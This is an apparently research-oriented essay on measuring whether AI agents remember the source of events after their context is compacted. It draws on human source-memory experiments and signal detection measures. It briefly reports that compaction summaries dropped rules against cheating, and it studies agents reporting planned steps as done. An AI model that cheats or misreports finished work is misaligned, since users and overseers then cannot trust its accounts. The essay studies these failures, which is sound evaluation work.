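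Scores for finished work can also hide losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made agents compact at different points during long programming and research tasks. For the two models with million-token windows, the timing made no measurable difference to the scores. Yet in one benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about one of the task's three rules against cheating. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files, whereas the rules exist only in its context. The same is true of much information about source. A file on disk can show that an edit exists, but it may not show whether the user asked for it. Chen and colleagues also found cases in which an agent needed the status of the facts, as well as the facts themselves, to continue well.

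### A source-monitoring design with a content score

Jin and colleagues based their memory system, MemIR, on the source monitoring framework, but they tested it on LoCoMo's four answerable categories and on BEAM-100K, which are poor measures of whether a system keeps track of sources.

Using GPT-4.1-mini, MemIR got a judge score of 89.5 on LoCoMo's single-fact questions, against 87.4 for the next best system. But it trailed the best rival on questions that combine facts, 70.2 to 74.8. On BEAM-100K it averaged 48.26, against 40.68 for the next best system, SimpleMem. Its largest leads over the best rival in each category were on unanswerable questions (37.5 to 25.0) and contradictions (32.3 to 20.6). If the 400 questions divide evenly among the ten categories, the lead on unanswerable questions is five questions out of 40.

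These results are evidence that MemIR finds and combines content better than its rivals, and that it more often recognises when the history contains no answer. Jin and colleagues also report gains on "tasks requiring source tracking", but neither benchmark has such a category. In their opening example, the system has to count the screenplays a character has written and notice that several mentions may refer to the same script. In their case study, an appointment moves from 3 PM to 4 PM, and the system has to pick the newer time. Both test memory, but neither answer depends on whether someone reported, inferred or planned the event.

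MemIR's claim writer is instructed to avoid claims built around words like "said" or "asked" and to write down the underlying fact instead, much like the stripping in the table above. "The user said that the tests passed" would probably become "The tests passed". But the claim keeps a pointer to the original passage, so the source may still be recoverable, and MemIR might do well on questions about it. Jin and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed, but they scored those versions with the same content questions.

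To check how much a benchmark depends on source, a tester could leave MemIR's claims as they are, swap the speaker labels in the passages behind them, and run LoCoMo and BEAM-100K again. If the scores hardly changed, that would suggest the benchmarks barely test memory for source. Direct questions about who said what should reveal the swap.

### Is source just more content?

Source is itself a kind of content, so testers can measure it with the ordinary question format. If the user said the tests passed, for example, a benchmark can ask who said so. But testers have to report the score for those questions separately. Suppose a test has 90 content questions and 10 source questions with four options each. One agent gets 86 content questions and 2 source questions right, and another gets 80 and 8. Both score 88 percent, although the first did no better on source questions than if it had guessed.

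Source questions also need to be scored differently from content questions. An agent can rarely guess an error message, but with four classes it will guess the right source a quarter of the time. An agent that has forgotten an event should also not count as having confused its source. One way to separate the two failures is to report conditional source accuracy, the share of correct source answers among events that the agent recognises as having occurred. If an agent recognises eight of ten events and gives the right class for four of those eight, its conditional source accuracy is 50 percent.

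Two benchmarks from 2026 do test for source directly. Zhan and colleagues have a model pick out the message that established each memory. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) describe chains in which a witness tells one source, who tells the next, and ask a model how each source learned the fact. They score the source types separately from the answers the model gives in ordinary use. Some models made no errors on a single chain, but GPT-4o-mini labelled 41 of 60 relayed reports as first-hand even when the chain was spelled out.

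A related experiment by Jiao and colleagues shows why the separate score matters. They gave GPT-4o sets of web pages that all repeated a claim from one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess. When they asked about the origin directly, GPT-4o judged 97 of 100 cases correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. The models in these tests read short texts, not compacted histories of their own work. Neither benchmark separates an agent's plans from its finished actions. The chains in LaunderBench contain only observation, testimony and hearsay, and Zhan and colleagues derive each label from the role of the message's sender, which is the same for plans and finished actions.

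## Adapting human source-memory experiments to agents

To test an agent's memory for source, the tester needs to control where each event comes from and ask about the source directly. Psychologists use different designs to study different source confusions, but in most of them participants perform, imagine, watch or read a set of items, wait for some time, and then say where each item came from. Each of these three parts has a counterpart in an agent's work, although delay alone has little effect because the agent loses nothing until its history is compacted.

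### Performed, imagined and watched acts

R. E. Anderson (1984) studied people's memories of tracing patterns and found that they confused real tracings more easily with imagined tracings than with patterns they had only looked at. *The contextualization of input and output events in memory* (Koriat, Ben-Zur and Druch, 1991) cites Anderson for the finding that the usual error is to mistake an imagined act for a real one. An agent that remembers a planned migration as finished errs in the same direction.

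Goff and Roediger (1998) found in *Imagination inflation for action events* that the more often people imagined an act, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it. In the first session, participants heard statements such as "Break the toothpick", performed some of the acts and imagined others. In the second, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined performing acts one, three or five times, including some new ones. In the third, they had to pick out the statements from the first session and say whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one in that session. Repeated imagining increased false memories even of acts that had not come up in the first session. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants performed or imagined acts on a walk around a campus, and imagining an act once was enough to produce false memories of performing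 it two weeks later.

An agent that keeps restating a plan is the closest equivalent to a person repeatedly imagining an action. For example, the agent may mention the live migration in its reasoning, in a message to the user and under "next steps" in two successive summaries. A tester can imitate Goff and Roediger's second session by including a plan in the log one, three or five times, then checking whether more repetitions make the agent more likely to remember the action as done. The result may differ from the human one, because each restatement also repeats that the action hasn't happened yet.

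People also come to remember other people's acts as their own, as Lindner and colleagues (2010) demonstrated in *Observation Inflation*. According to *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, their participants performed some simple instructions, such as "Shake the bottle", and only read others. They then watched another person carry out some acts they had performed and some they had not. In a surprise test two weeks later, they were more likely to falsely remember performing an act if they had watched it. The Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others' Actions* reports that this happened even when participants had been warned about the effect.

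In a version for agents, a subagent can take the place of the other person. The main agent can perform some steps and only read about others, then receive a subagent's record of carrying out some of both. The form of that record may affect the results. Kashihara, Kanayama and colleagues (2017), in *Attentive Observation Is Essential for the Misattribution of Agency to Self-Performance*, asked some of their 54 participants to watch objects in the background of the video instead of the actor, and concluded that the effect depends on attending to the act. An experiment with agents could roughly reproduce this by passing on the subagent's full list of tool calls in some runs and only its closing message in others.

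### Planned and completed acts

Output monitoring is judging whether a planned act has been performed. Koriat and Ben-Zur (1988), in *Remembering that I did it*, distinguish marking an act as complete when it happens from looking for evidence of it afterwards. An agent does the first when it ticks a step off its task list, and the second when it has to work out from a summary whether the step happened.

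An experiment by Koriat and colleagues shows that people can remember an act well and still be wrong about when it happened. Forty students worked in pairs on 48 small tasks, such as stirring the water in a cup, each performing half and watching a partner perform the rest. Everyone changed partners halfway through. The students then sorted a list of 72 tasks into those from the first half, those from the second half and new ones. They recognised 98.3 percent of their own acts and 94.2 percent of their partners'. But of the acts they recognised, they put only 84.1 percent of their own in the right half, compared with 93.6 percent of their partners'. In most of the extra errors, they placed one of their own acts from the first half in the second.

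Every act on the students' lists was either done or new, so the experiment did not test whether they could tell plans from completed acts. It is relevant to agents because they repeat the same actions many times. Koriat and colleagues give the example of people who know that they lock their front door but cannot tell whether they locked it today. Similarly, an agent that has run the tests 15 times might not be able to tell whether it ran them after its last edit, which is the run that matters. A probe about a repeated action therefore has to specify the occasion.

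In a task that comes closer to the migration error, students at the University of Georgia rated 300 words for pleasantness and had to press a certain key whenever a word named an animal. If they remembered already pressing that key for the same animal, they had to press a second key instead. Four of the animals came up twice, so at the second showing the students had to judge whether they had already carried out their intention. The table shows the average responses at the second showing for the 35 students who took the basic version.

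| At the first showing | Claimed an earlier response | Responded as if for the first time | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed the key | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Missed the animal | 49% | 35% | 16% |

The students in the bottom row had intended to respond but had not, yet about half the time they claimed that they had. They had no key press to remember, so they may have remembered the word and assumed that they had dealt with it properly. An agent could similarly assume that a migration ran if its summary discusses the migration at length without saying whether it did. In two further experiments, false claims were about as common, but they did not significantly outnumber correct answers.

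In one of those experiments, each time students responded to a word as if for the first time, they also had to say whether the word had come up before. Students who had forgotten their own earlier response still remembered the word in every case.

### Suggested and inferred events

In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed people a picture, then gave them a text that mentioned objects the picture did not contain. When asked only whether they had seen each object, many people said yes to ones that only the text had mentioned. When asked whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, people largely avoided this error.

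To adapt this design, a tester could have an agent open the code of the customer form and later read an outdated guide that lists a field the form does not have. The tester would then ask the agent where it learned about the field. This tests the speaker recorded in the label, because the code and the guide are both reported sources and the four classes alone would not reveal a confusion between them.

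Inferences need a different design because an experimenter cannot directly control what people conclude. The usual solution is to show people an effect without its cause. In one series of photographs, a woman in a supermarket picked up oranges from the floor. Viewers later tended to "recognise" a photograph they had never seen, in which she pulled an orange from the bottom of the stack. These errors became more common as the delay grew from 20 minutes to two days. Seeing a cause did not make people more likely to falsely recognise its effect.

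The migration log already contains an inference from effect to cause, since the agent got the message "connection refused" and reasoned that the copy's server must be off. If agents resemble people here, they should misremember conclusions like this one as observations more often than they misremember predictions that way. A test should therefore include both kinds of inference.

### The run, the compactions and the probes

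The agent's run takes the place of the study phase. In a human experiment, the researcher decides who performs which act, but an agent left to itself would probably perform the routine steps and only plan the risky ones. A model could then guess from a step's content whether it was performed or only planned. People also rely on content when their memory fails. For example, they tend to misattribute a sportscaster's remark about a cold front to a weatherman.

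Rotating content across sources prevents the content itself from hinting at its source. In one experiment, Koriat and colleagues had participants read some words and work out others from a few letters. They rotated the words across participants so that each word served in every role, including as a new word in the test. A tester can do the same with 50 events and five matched logs. The agent performs each event in one log, is told about it in another, infers it in a third and plans it in a fourth, and the event is absent from the fifth. Every log then contains ten events of each class and leaves out ten.

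The easiest way to make the logs is to start with one real run, keep its main work, and insert the events at the same points in each version. The model under test should write the prose so that all the logs sound like its own work. The model can continue from an edited log as it would from any other. But edited logs may contain small inconsistencies. The inserted events also have to be incidental to the main work, because a later step that depended on one would reveal its class, and a summariser is most likely to drop incidental events. The tester should also label the events in a few unedited runs and check whether the errors there are similar.

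Compactions replace the delay used in human experiments, because a person's memory fades over a week but a stored log doesn't change. The tester adds the same further work to all five logs until the compactor runs, and can continue through three or five compactions, saving the compacted text each time. The instructions to the agent and the compactor should not mention a memory test, just as participants in the observation inflation experiments did not expect one.

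After compaction, the tester puts each probe to a fresh copy of the agent, started from the same saved text, so that one question cannot reveal the answer to another. Experimenters cannot do this with human subjects. The agent's tools should be off during the probes, because checking the old log or the database would hide what the compacted text had lost.

### One event in five logs

One of the 50 events can come from entry 3 of the migration log, where the agent says it will add a test for foreign numbers later. The table lists the contents of each matched log.

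| Log | Correct class | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| A | performed | The agent calls a tool to save a test for foreign numbers; the result is "saved" |
| B | reported | The user writes that they have added a test for foreign numbers |
| C | inferred | The agent sees a French phone number in the test data and reasons that the user must have added a test for foreign numbers |
| D | planned | The agent writes that it will add a test for foreign numbers later |
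| E | none | Nothing about foreign numbers |

All five logs get the same probe: "What does your record of this session support about a test for foreign phone numbers?" The agent chooses one of five answers:

- I added it.
- A person, another agent, a document or a tool told me that it had been added.
- I concluded that it had been added, but nothing I read said so.
- I intended to add it and have not done so.
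- It did not come up.

The last option corresponds to "new" or "not presented" in the human tests. "It did not happen" would be a poor substitute because the agent in log D has not added the test, so both that answer and the planned one would be true.

For log E, this probe is a lure, meaning a probe about a plausible event that is not in the log. Log A also needs lures, and one could be "a test for phone numbers with extensions", an event that appears in other logs. Every event is absent from exactly one log, so the lures as a group are exactly as plausible as the real events. This is hard to achieve with lures written separately, which may sound too odd or too ordinary.

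Some extra lures should combine parts of two real events. For example, the migration log contains a dry run on the live database and a failed attempt to migrate the copy, so a tester can ask about a dry run on the copy. People make this kind of error when two episodes are alike. In one experiment, 48 students saw photographs of two restaurant visits and two morning routines. They tended to accept a vase from one restaurant when it appeared in a picture of the other, but not when it appeared in a picture of a morning routine. A database and its copy are at least as easy to mix up as two restaurants. The tester should report results for these lures separately because they are not part of the rotation.

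The order of the options has to vary because a model may favour an option for its position. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, included option order as a factor when they gave a human word-pair test to six models. With five options, five orders are enough to put each option in each position once. The whole test then takes 50 events × 5 logs × 5 orders, or 1,250 probes, for each compactor.

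### What the two controls measure

In the first control, the agent answers the same probes with its full history instead of its compacted memory. The logs must be short enough to leave room for a probe in the context window. Any errors in this control may come from an ambiguous probe, a wrong label or the model's difficulty with long texts, but not from compaction. If the agent chose the right class for 94 percent of events with the full history and 61 percent after compaction, compaction would account for only 33 of the 39 percentage points of error.

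The tester should correct faulty labels and probes before running the compacted condition, but otherwise keep the events that the agent gets wrong with the full history. Dropping them all would leave only the easy events, so the test would cover few of the cases where sources are hardest to tell apart.

The second control gives the model no history at all, only the opening instructions that the five logs share. It shows what the model can guess. Suppose that for some event the model gives the five answers with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>5</sub>. It cannot tell which log a probe belongs to, and each answer is correct for exactly one of the five logs, so its expected share of correct answers is

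(*p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>4</sub> + *p*<sub>5</sub>) / 5 = 1/5

The model will average 20 percent whatever guessing strategy it uses. A score clearly above that would mean something in the probe differs between logs, such as a phrase copied from only one version. The answers are useful even at 20 percent because they show which class the model chooses most often when it has no evidence. A model that usually answers "I added it" about events it has no evidence about will also appear to be good at remembering its own actions.

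Unedited logs have no rotation, so the 20 percent figure does not apply to them. Even without any history, a model might guess correctly that an agent wrote its own script and was told about the user's tests. If it got 45 percent right this way, a score of 50 percent after compaction would be weak evidence that the compacted text had kept the sources. The tester therefore needs the no-history control to interpret scores from unedited logs.

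### Where the analogy fails

People judge source partly from sights, sounds and feelings that no log contains, so findings about the vividness of memories do not carry over directly to agents. But text has its own cues. A duration, an exit code or a row count usually comes from a tool's output, so a sentence containing one may look like the record of a completed act. The Georgia students offer a loose parallel. They correctly remembered 70 percent of their completed responses when they only pressed the key, and 88 percent when they also said the animal's name aloud. To test whether an agent relies on detail, a tester could write some of the plans in as much detail as the completed acts. If the agent mistook these plans for finished work more often than the less detailed ones, detail would be misleading it in roughly the way that a vivid imagining misleads a person.

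Whether an agent is likely to remember watched acts as its own depends on why people do. Lindner and colleagues started from research suggesting that someone who watches an act simulates it and so forms a motor record of it. A language model has no motor system, so that explanation gives little reason to expect the effect in an agent. But when other researchers kept participants' motor systems busy while they watched, false memories did not fall as that explanation predicts. *Observation inflation as source confusion* treats the effect as a mix-up between two similar memories. That could happen wherever two records look alike, and a subagent's list of calls looks very much like the main agent's own. The human results are a good reason to run the test on agents, but they do not predict its outcome.

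A more serious difference is that an agent's summary can contain the word "planned". Human memories normally lack such labels, so one could object that an agent which reads the label is showing reading comprehension, not source monitoring. Someone choosing a compactor can accept this, because they want the summary to keep the right label. But the objection does count against claims about how well a model judges sources. To test such claims, the tester should report results separately for events that the compacted text labels correctly, labels wrongly or doesn't label. Only the unlabelled events show what the agent can work out from other evidence. If there are too few of them, the tester can delete labels from a copy of the text and question the agent again.

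The wording of a probe can also give the answer away. "Did you run the migration?" suggests a completed act, and "the planned migration" states the class. A noun phrase such as "a test for foreign phone numbers" avoids both problems and can stay the same for every log. Log entries are harder to match in length. A performed event always has a call and a result, while a plan may be half a sentence, so a summariser may be more likely to keep performed events because they take up more of the log. Adding a sentence of relevant detail to the shorter entries reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. The no-history control cannot detect this problem because it leaves the entries out, but the tester can compare plans of different lengths to see how much length matters.

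Finally, direct questions about source could make an agent look more reliable than it is, because they may prompt care that it would not take in ordinary work. Lindsay and Johnson's participants did much better when the test made them consider where each object came from. Similarly, an agent might tell the user that a software test is in place, then correctly answer "I intended to add it" when asked about the source.

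To check for this indirectly, the tester can ask a separate copy of the agent to write a handover note for a colleague, in a request that doesn't mention sources or memory, and compare each claim in the note with the log. The note will not cover every event, so it cannot replace the probes, but the tester can compare the two on the events it does cover. If the agent gets an event's source class wrong in the note but right in the probe, the compacted text held enough information and the agent did not use it when writing the note. In that case, developers could have the agent answer source questions after each compaction, before it continues. They would have to test whether this helps, because people kept claiming to have done things they had only watched, even after a warning.

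## Accuracy, sensitivity and response bias

The tester counts how often the agent gave each answer to probes about each kind of event. From these counts, the tester needs to measure both how well the agent separates the classes and which class it favours when unsure. The share of correct answers is not enough, because two compactors can have the same share even though one makes the agent skip unfinished steps and the other makes it repeat finished ones.

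### Two compactors with equal scores

The table below contains hypothetical results for two compactors, X and Y. To keep the arithmetic short, it leaves out reported and inferred events. For each compactor, the tester probes 100 performed events, 100 planned events and 100 lures, and the agent chooses among three answers.

| Compactor | Probe about | "Performed" | "Planned" | "Did not come up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
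| X | performed event | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| X | planned event | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| X | lure | 9 | 3 | 88 |
| Y | performed event | 48 | 24 | 28 |
| Y | planned event | 24 | 48 | 28 |
| Y | lure | 6 | 6 | 88 |

The agent gets 184 of the 300 probes right with either compactor, a raw accuracy of 61.3 percent. Conditional source accuracy, averaged over performed and planned events, is also the same for both, at 66.7 percent. With X, the agent recognises 72 events of each class and correctly classes 60 of the performed events (83.3 percent) and 36 of the planned events (50 percent). With Y, it correctly classes 48 of the 72 it recognises in each class (66.7 percent).

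But the agent mistakes 36 planned events for performed ones with X, and 24 with Y. If each of those events were a database migration, the agent would skip 12 more migrations with X than with Y. It makes the opposite error less often with X, mistaking 12 performed events for planned ones, compared with 24 with Y. These two differences cancel out, so the average doesn't reflect the extra skipped migrations.

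### What conditional source accuracy mixes together

Psychologists often use the same score, which Berres, Erdfelder and Kuhlmann call the average conditional source identification measure in *Does sleep benefit source memory?* (2024). They report it alongside other measures but warn that it reflects item memory and guessing as well as source memory, citing a 1996 analysis by Murnane and Bayen.

Guessing whether an event came up can lower the score even if memory stays the same. Suppose two agents each remember 60 of 100 events and name the right source for 45 of them. The first answers "did not come up" to the other 40 probes and scores 45/60, or 75 percent. The second guesses that 20 of those 40 events did come up, gets half of their sources right by chance, and scores 55/80, or 69 percent. An agent that guesses this way will also accept lures, so lures reveal the guessing. In the results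 for X and Y, the agent accepts 12 lures with either compactor, so guessing does not distort the comparison.

Guesses about the source can inflate the score. An agent with no source memory that always answers "performed" gets every recognised performed event right and every planned one wrong. Averaging its accuracy on the two classes gives 50 percent, which is chance. But if the test had 150 recognised performed events and 50 planned ones, pooling them would give the same agent 75 percent. Averaging by class prevents this inflation, but it doesn't show which answer the agent favours.

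Scoring source memory only for events that an agent recognises can also miss some of what it remembers. Starns, Hicks and colleagues, in *Source memory for unrecognized items*, found that people could often name the source of studied words they had just called new. This happened when people were told that 25 percent of the test words were old, which made them cautious about answering "old", but not when they were told 75 percent. A tester could check an agent for the same effect by asking for its best guess about the source even after it answers "did not come up".

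These problems do not always change a study's conclusions. *Emotional valence boosts partial and specific source memory* reports that conditional scores gave results very similar to those of a processing-tree model, which estimates memory and guessing separately. But for X and Y, the score does not show the difference an engineer would most want to know about.

### Evidence and a cut-off

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated sensations as noisy measurements. On this view, a person who repeatedly lifts weights of 20 and 18 grams will sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier because it felt heavier that time, not because they were guessing.

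The same reasoning can apply when an agent judges whether it performed an event it recognises. Each event could be scored by how strongly the agent's information suggests that the agent performed it. An exit code in the compacted text would raise the score, and the words "next step" would lower it. Performed events score higher on average than planned ones, but some planned events also score high, perhaps because the summary describes them in detail. The agent answers "performed" whenever the score exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

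A hit is a performed event that the agent calls performed, and a false alarm is a planned event that it calls performed. The hit rate *H* is the share of performed events whose evidence is above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the same share for planned events. Suppose the evidence for each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for planned events and 2 for performed events. With these values and a cut-off of 0.5, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, get a hit rate of 93.3 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30.9 percent. Raising the cut-off to 1.5 would lower the false-alarm rate to 6.7 percent and the hit rate to 69.1 percent, because the agent would be less ready to answer "performed" on the same evidence.

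The tester cannot see the scale but can work back to it from the two rates. The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Two formulas then give the sensitivity *d*′ and the bias *c*:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A *d*′ of 0 means the agent cannot tell the classes apart. The bias, *c*, is how far the cut-off lies above their midpoint, also in standard deviations. It is negative if the agent leans towards "performed" and positive if it leans towards "planned". In the example with the cut-off at 0.5, *d*′ is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 and *c* is −(1.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5.

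The tester can apply the formulas to X and Y twice. For item detection, a hit is a real event that the agent says came up, and a false alarm is a lure that it says came up. For source discrimination, the tester uses only the recognised events.

| Judgement | Compactor | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came up or not | X | .72 | .12 | 1.76 | 0.30 |
| Came up or not | Y | .72 | .12 | 1.76 | 0.30 |
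| Performed or planned | X | .833 | .50 | 0.97 | −0.48 |
| Performed or planned | Y | .667 | .333 | 0.86 | 0 |

The two compactors score the same on item detection. For source discrimination, X's sensitivity is higher by 0.11, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.32 if the probes are independent, so it could easily be chance. The difference in bias is 0.48, about three times its standard error of 0.16. The agent therefore separates plans from completed acts about equally well with either text, but X's text makes it lean towards answering "performed".

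The distinction affects which repair a developer should try. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to call an item faulty, so measures to restore their ability to see faults would fail. Similarly, if X's text makes plans sound finished, an instruction to treat a step as unfinished unless the text records a result might help more than a longer summary. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It counted refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms, and found that changing the system prompt affected the models' bias more than their sensitivity. Refusing a request is a different task from remembering a source, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the agent.

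Models can have extreme response bias. In the word-pair test by Ranjan and colleagues, a model either copied a word the user supplied or generated its own, and later had to identify which it had done. In the version with a delay and no feedback, most of the six models had a *d*′ near 0. In 376 of 400 conversations, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed to the user every word it had generated itself. A tester who asked only about the user's words could have concluded that the model's memory was excellent.

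### ROC curves

The formulas for *d*′ and *c* assume that the evidence for both classes is normally distributed with the same spread. A tester cannot check this assumption from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, because for any such pair of rates there are two equal-spread normal distributions that fit. The check requires rates at several cut-offs. Plotting *H* against *F* for every possible cut-off gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

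The easiest way to get several cut-offs is to ask for a graded answer. Suppose the agent with Y's text rates each of its 144 recognised events on a four-point scale. The tester first counts only the top rating as "performed", then the top two, then the top three.

| Rating | Performed events | Planned events | *H* down to this rating | *F* down to this rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely performed | 24 | 8 | .33 | .11 |
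| Probably performed | 24 | 16 | .67 | .33 |
| Probably planned | 16 | 24 | .89 | .67 |
| Surely planned | 8 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

The second row reproduces the rates in Y's original results. In the last row both rates are 1, which is true of the end point of every ROC curve, so four ratings give three useful points. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes the same procedure for language models, using each confidence level as a separate cut-off.

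The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen performed event has more evidence behind it than a randomly chosen planned one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. Joining the points above with straight lines gives an area of 0.70. This method usually underestimates the area because the curve bows above the lines. A curve fitted assuming normal distributions gives 0.72.

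Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) tests the assumption about spread. If the evidence is normally distributed, the points fall on a straight line whose slope, *s*, is the spread of the planned events divided by the spread of the performed ones. The slope here is almost exactly 1, so equal spread is reasonable. If it isn't 1, the tester can use a measure that allows for unequal spreads:

*d*<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × (*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*))

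When *s* = 1, this is the ordinary *d*′. X's original results include no ratings, so its slope is unknown. If both compactors had a slope of 0.8, which is typical when people separate old items from new ones, X would score 1.07 and Y 0.86. If both had a slope of 1.25, X would score 0.85 and Y 0.86. X's small lead in sensitivity could therefore come from the choice of formula alone.

The lead disappears under a different theory, in which the agent has the same source information with both compactors and only its guessing differs. Suppose the compacted text states the source of a third of the recognised events, and the agent guesses "performed" for 75 percent of the rest with X and 50 percent with Y. That would produce exactly the observed rates, and the ROC would be a straight line instead of a curve. The lures fit this theory too, because the agent calls 9 of the 12 accepted lures "performed"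 with X and 6 of 12 with Y.

The threshold model is plausible for agents, since a summary either contains the words "ran" or "will run" or it doesn't. Human source memory is hard to assign to one theory, because source ROC curves range from nearly straight to clearly curved across experiments. *Signal Detection and Threshold Models of Source Memory* fitted a model of each type to five experiments that manipulated bias, and concluded that both were valid measurement tools. Under both theories, X and Y differ mainly in bias.

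A tester who cares only about sensitivity can give the agent two events, one performed and one planned, and ask which it performed. The agent then only has to compare the events, without using a cut-off. If the assumptions behind *d*′ hold, it should choose correctly about 75 percent of the time with X and 73 percent with Y. As with the answer options, the tester has to vary the order, in this case by presenting every pair both ways. This test cannot detect the bias that makes X skip more steps, so it can supplement the ordinary probes but not replace them.

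### Rates of zero and one

With a good compactor, the agent may classify every performed event correctly. The hit rate is then 1, *z*(1) is infinite, and *d*′ is either infinite or undefined. The usual corrections lower the hit rate slightly, because the agent would probably make a mistake eventually if the test continued.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of events in each class. If an agent labels all 20 performed events and 2 of 20 planned events as "performed", its corrected rates are 20.5/21 and 2.5/21, and *d*′ is 3.16. Another common correction changes only rates of 0 or 1. Here it changes the hit rate from 1 to 19.5/20, and *d*′ is 3.24. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this second method gives biased estimates and may be less satisfactory, although they use it in their own worked example because it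 is more common. Advocates of the log-linear correction recommend applying it even when no rate is 0 or 1. It barely changes *d*′ in large samples, and X's would fall only from 0.97 to 0.95.

Both corrections make the score depend on the number of events. After the log-linear correction, a perfect hit rate has a *z* of 1.98 with 20 events and 2.81 with 200. Ranjan and colleagues computed *d*′ separately for each conversation, and their shorter conversations tested only five words from each source. With five words per source, the log-linear correction would cap *d*′ at 2.77 even for a model that made no mistakes. A tester should compare compactors on equal numbers of events and, if each run is short, pool the counts from similar runs before computing *d*′. Wixted adds that frequent extreme rates usually mean the test is flawed, for example because it is too easy. A harder set of events would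 then be better than any correction.

### More than two classes

The simplest way to extend these measures to all four classes is to apply them to the six possible pairs. For each pair, the tester keeps only the events that belong to one of the two classes and that the agent also assigned to one of the two, then computes *d*′ and *c* as before. A compactor may do well at separating plans from completed acts but badly at separating the agent's own conclusions from what it was told. A single score for all four classes would hide this difference.

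Each pairwise *d*′ excludes answers outside its pair, however. If the agent labels 40 of 100 planned events as reported, those errors do not affect the *d*′ for performed and planned events. The tester should publish the full table of counts with the pairwise scores so that readers can see the excluded answers.

A more complete method analyses recognition and source together. *Recognition and Source Memory as Multivariate Decision Processes* (Banks, 2000) extends signal detection from one dimension to several. With two sources, one axis represents the overall strength of the memory, and the other represents how far the evidence favours one source over the other. A line across the first axis separates events the person recognises from those they call new, and a line across the second separates the two sources.

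A single axis for strength would not be enough. With X, the agent recognises performed and planned events equally often, so that axis would put both classes in the same place and predict a source *d*′ of 0 instead of 0.97. Human results also conflict with a single axis. In one experiment, people distinguished old words from new ones with a *d*′ of 1.13 for words from one source and 1.14 for words from the other. If they had judged source by familiarity alone, source *d*′ would have been only 0.01, but it was 1.10.

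Later versions of the model let the two axes correlate, because people judge the source better when they remember the item strongly. The tester calculated the scores for X and Y from recognised events only, which tend to be the well-remembered ones, so the scores probably overstate how well the agent could judge the sources of all 200 events. The comparison between compactors is less affected, since the agent recognised 72 percent of events with each.

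These models need a lot of data. A model for two sources and six-point ratings had 19 parameters, and a model for four sources could need up to three source axes instead of one. Pairwise scores are the practical choice for most tests of compactors.

### What the scale is in a language model

In people, the evidence scale represents something like a feeling of familiarity, which varies with random noise in the nervous system. A language model set to always give its most probable answer normally gives the same response to the same text, so most of the variation comes from differences between events and between the sentences that describe them. The scale can still be useful, but the tester has to decide how to measure it.

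Answer probabilities are the most direct candidate. Before a model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes these probabilities at the answer position and rescales them over the valid options. For a source probe, the tester could use the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "performed" to that of "planned". Zero would be the natural cut-off, and the tester could vary it to trace out the ROC curve without asking the agent for a rating.

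But most deployed models do not reveal these probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes. The probabilities can also reflect the layout of the question as much as the memory. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by a person or an AI, found that the answer often depended on which option came first, and so averaged the preference over both orders. If a model reasons before it answers, it has usually reached a conclusion by the time it answers, so the answer's probability may be close to 1 even if the model wavered earlier.

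Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. The tester asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and uses the share of "performed" answers as the evidence. Ten samples give only 11 possible values, so the tester cannot reliably distinguish an answer the model would give 97 percent of the time from one it would always give. The share also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Raising it from 1 to 2 reduces a 90 percent preference between two single-token answers to 75 percent, even though the compacted text is the same. Repeated sampling also uses more resources. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that, in tests of the model Qwen3-32B, repeatedly sampling the model's stated confidence took 6.8 times the resources of the baseline.

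Stated confidence is the easiest of the three to collect and works with any model, because the tester only asks for a percentage or a rating. However, models tend to repeat a few high values. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. If nearly all ratings are the same, nearly all the points on the ROC curve coincide. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations* reduces the problem by averaging the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, but this again requires access to probabilities.

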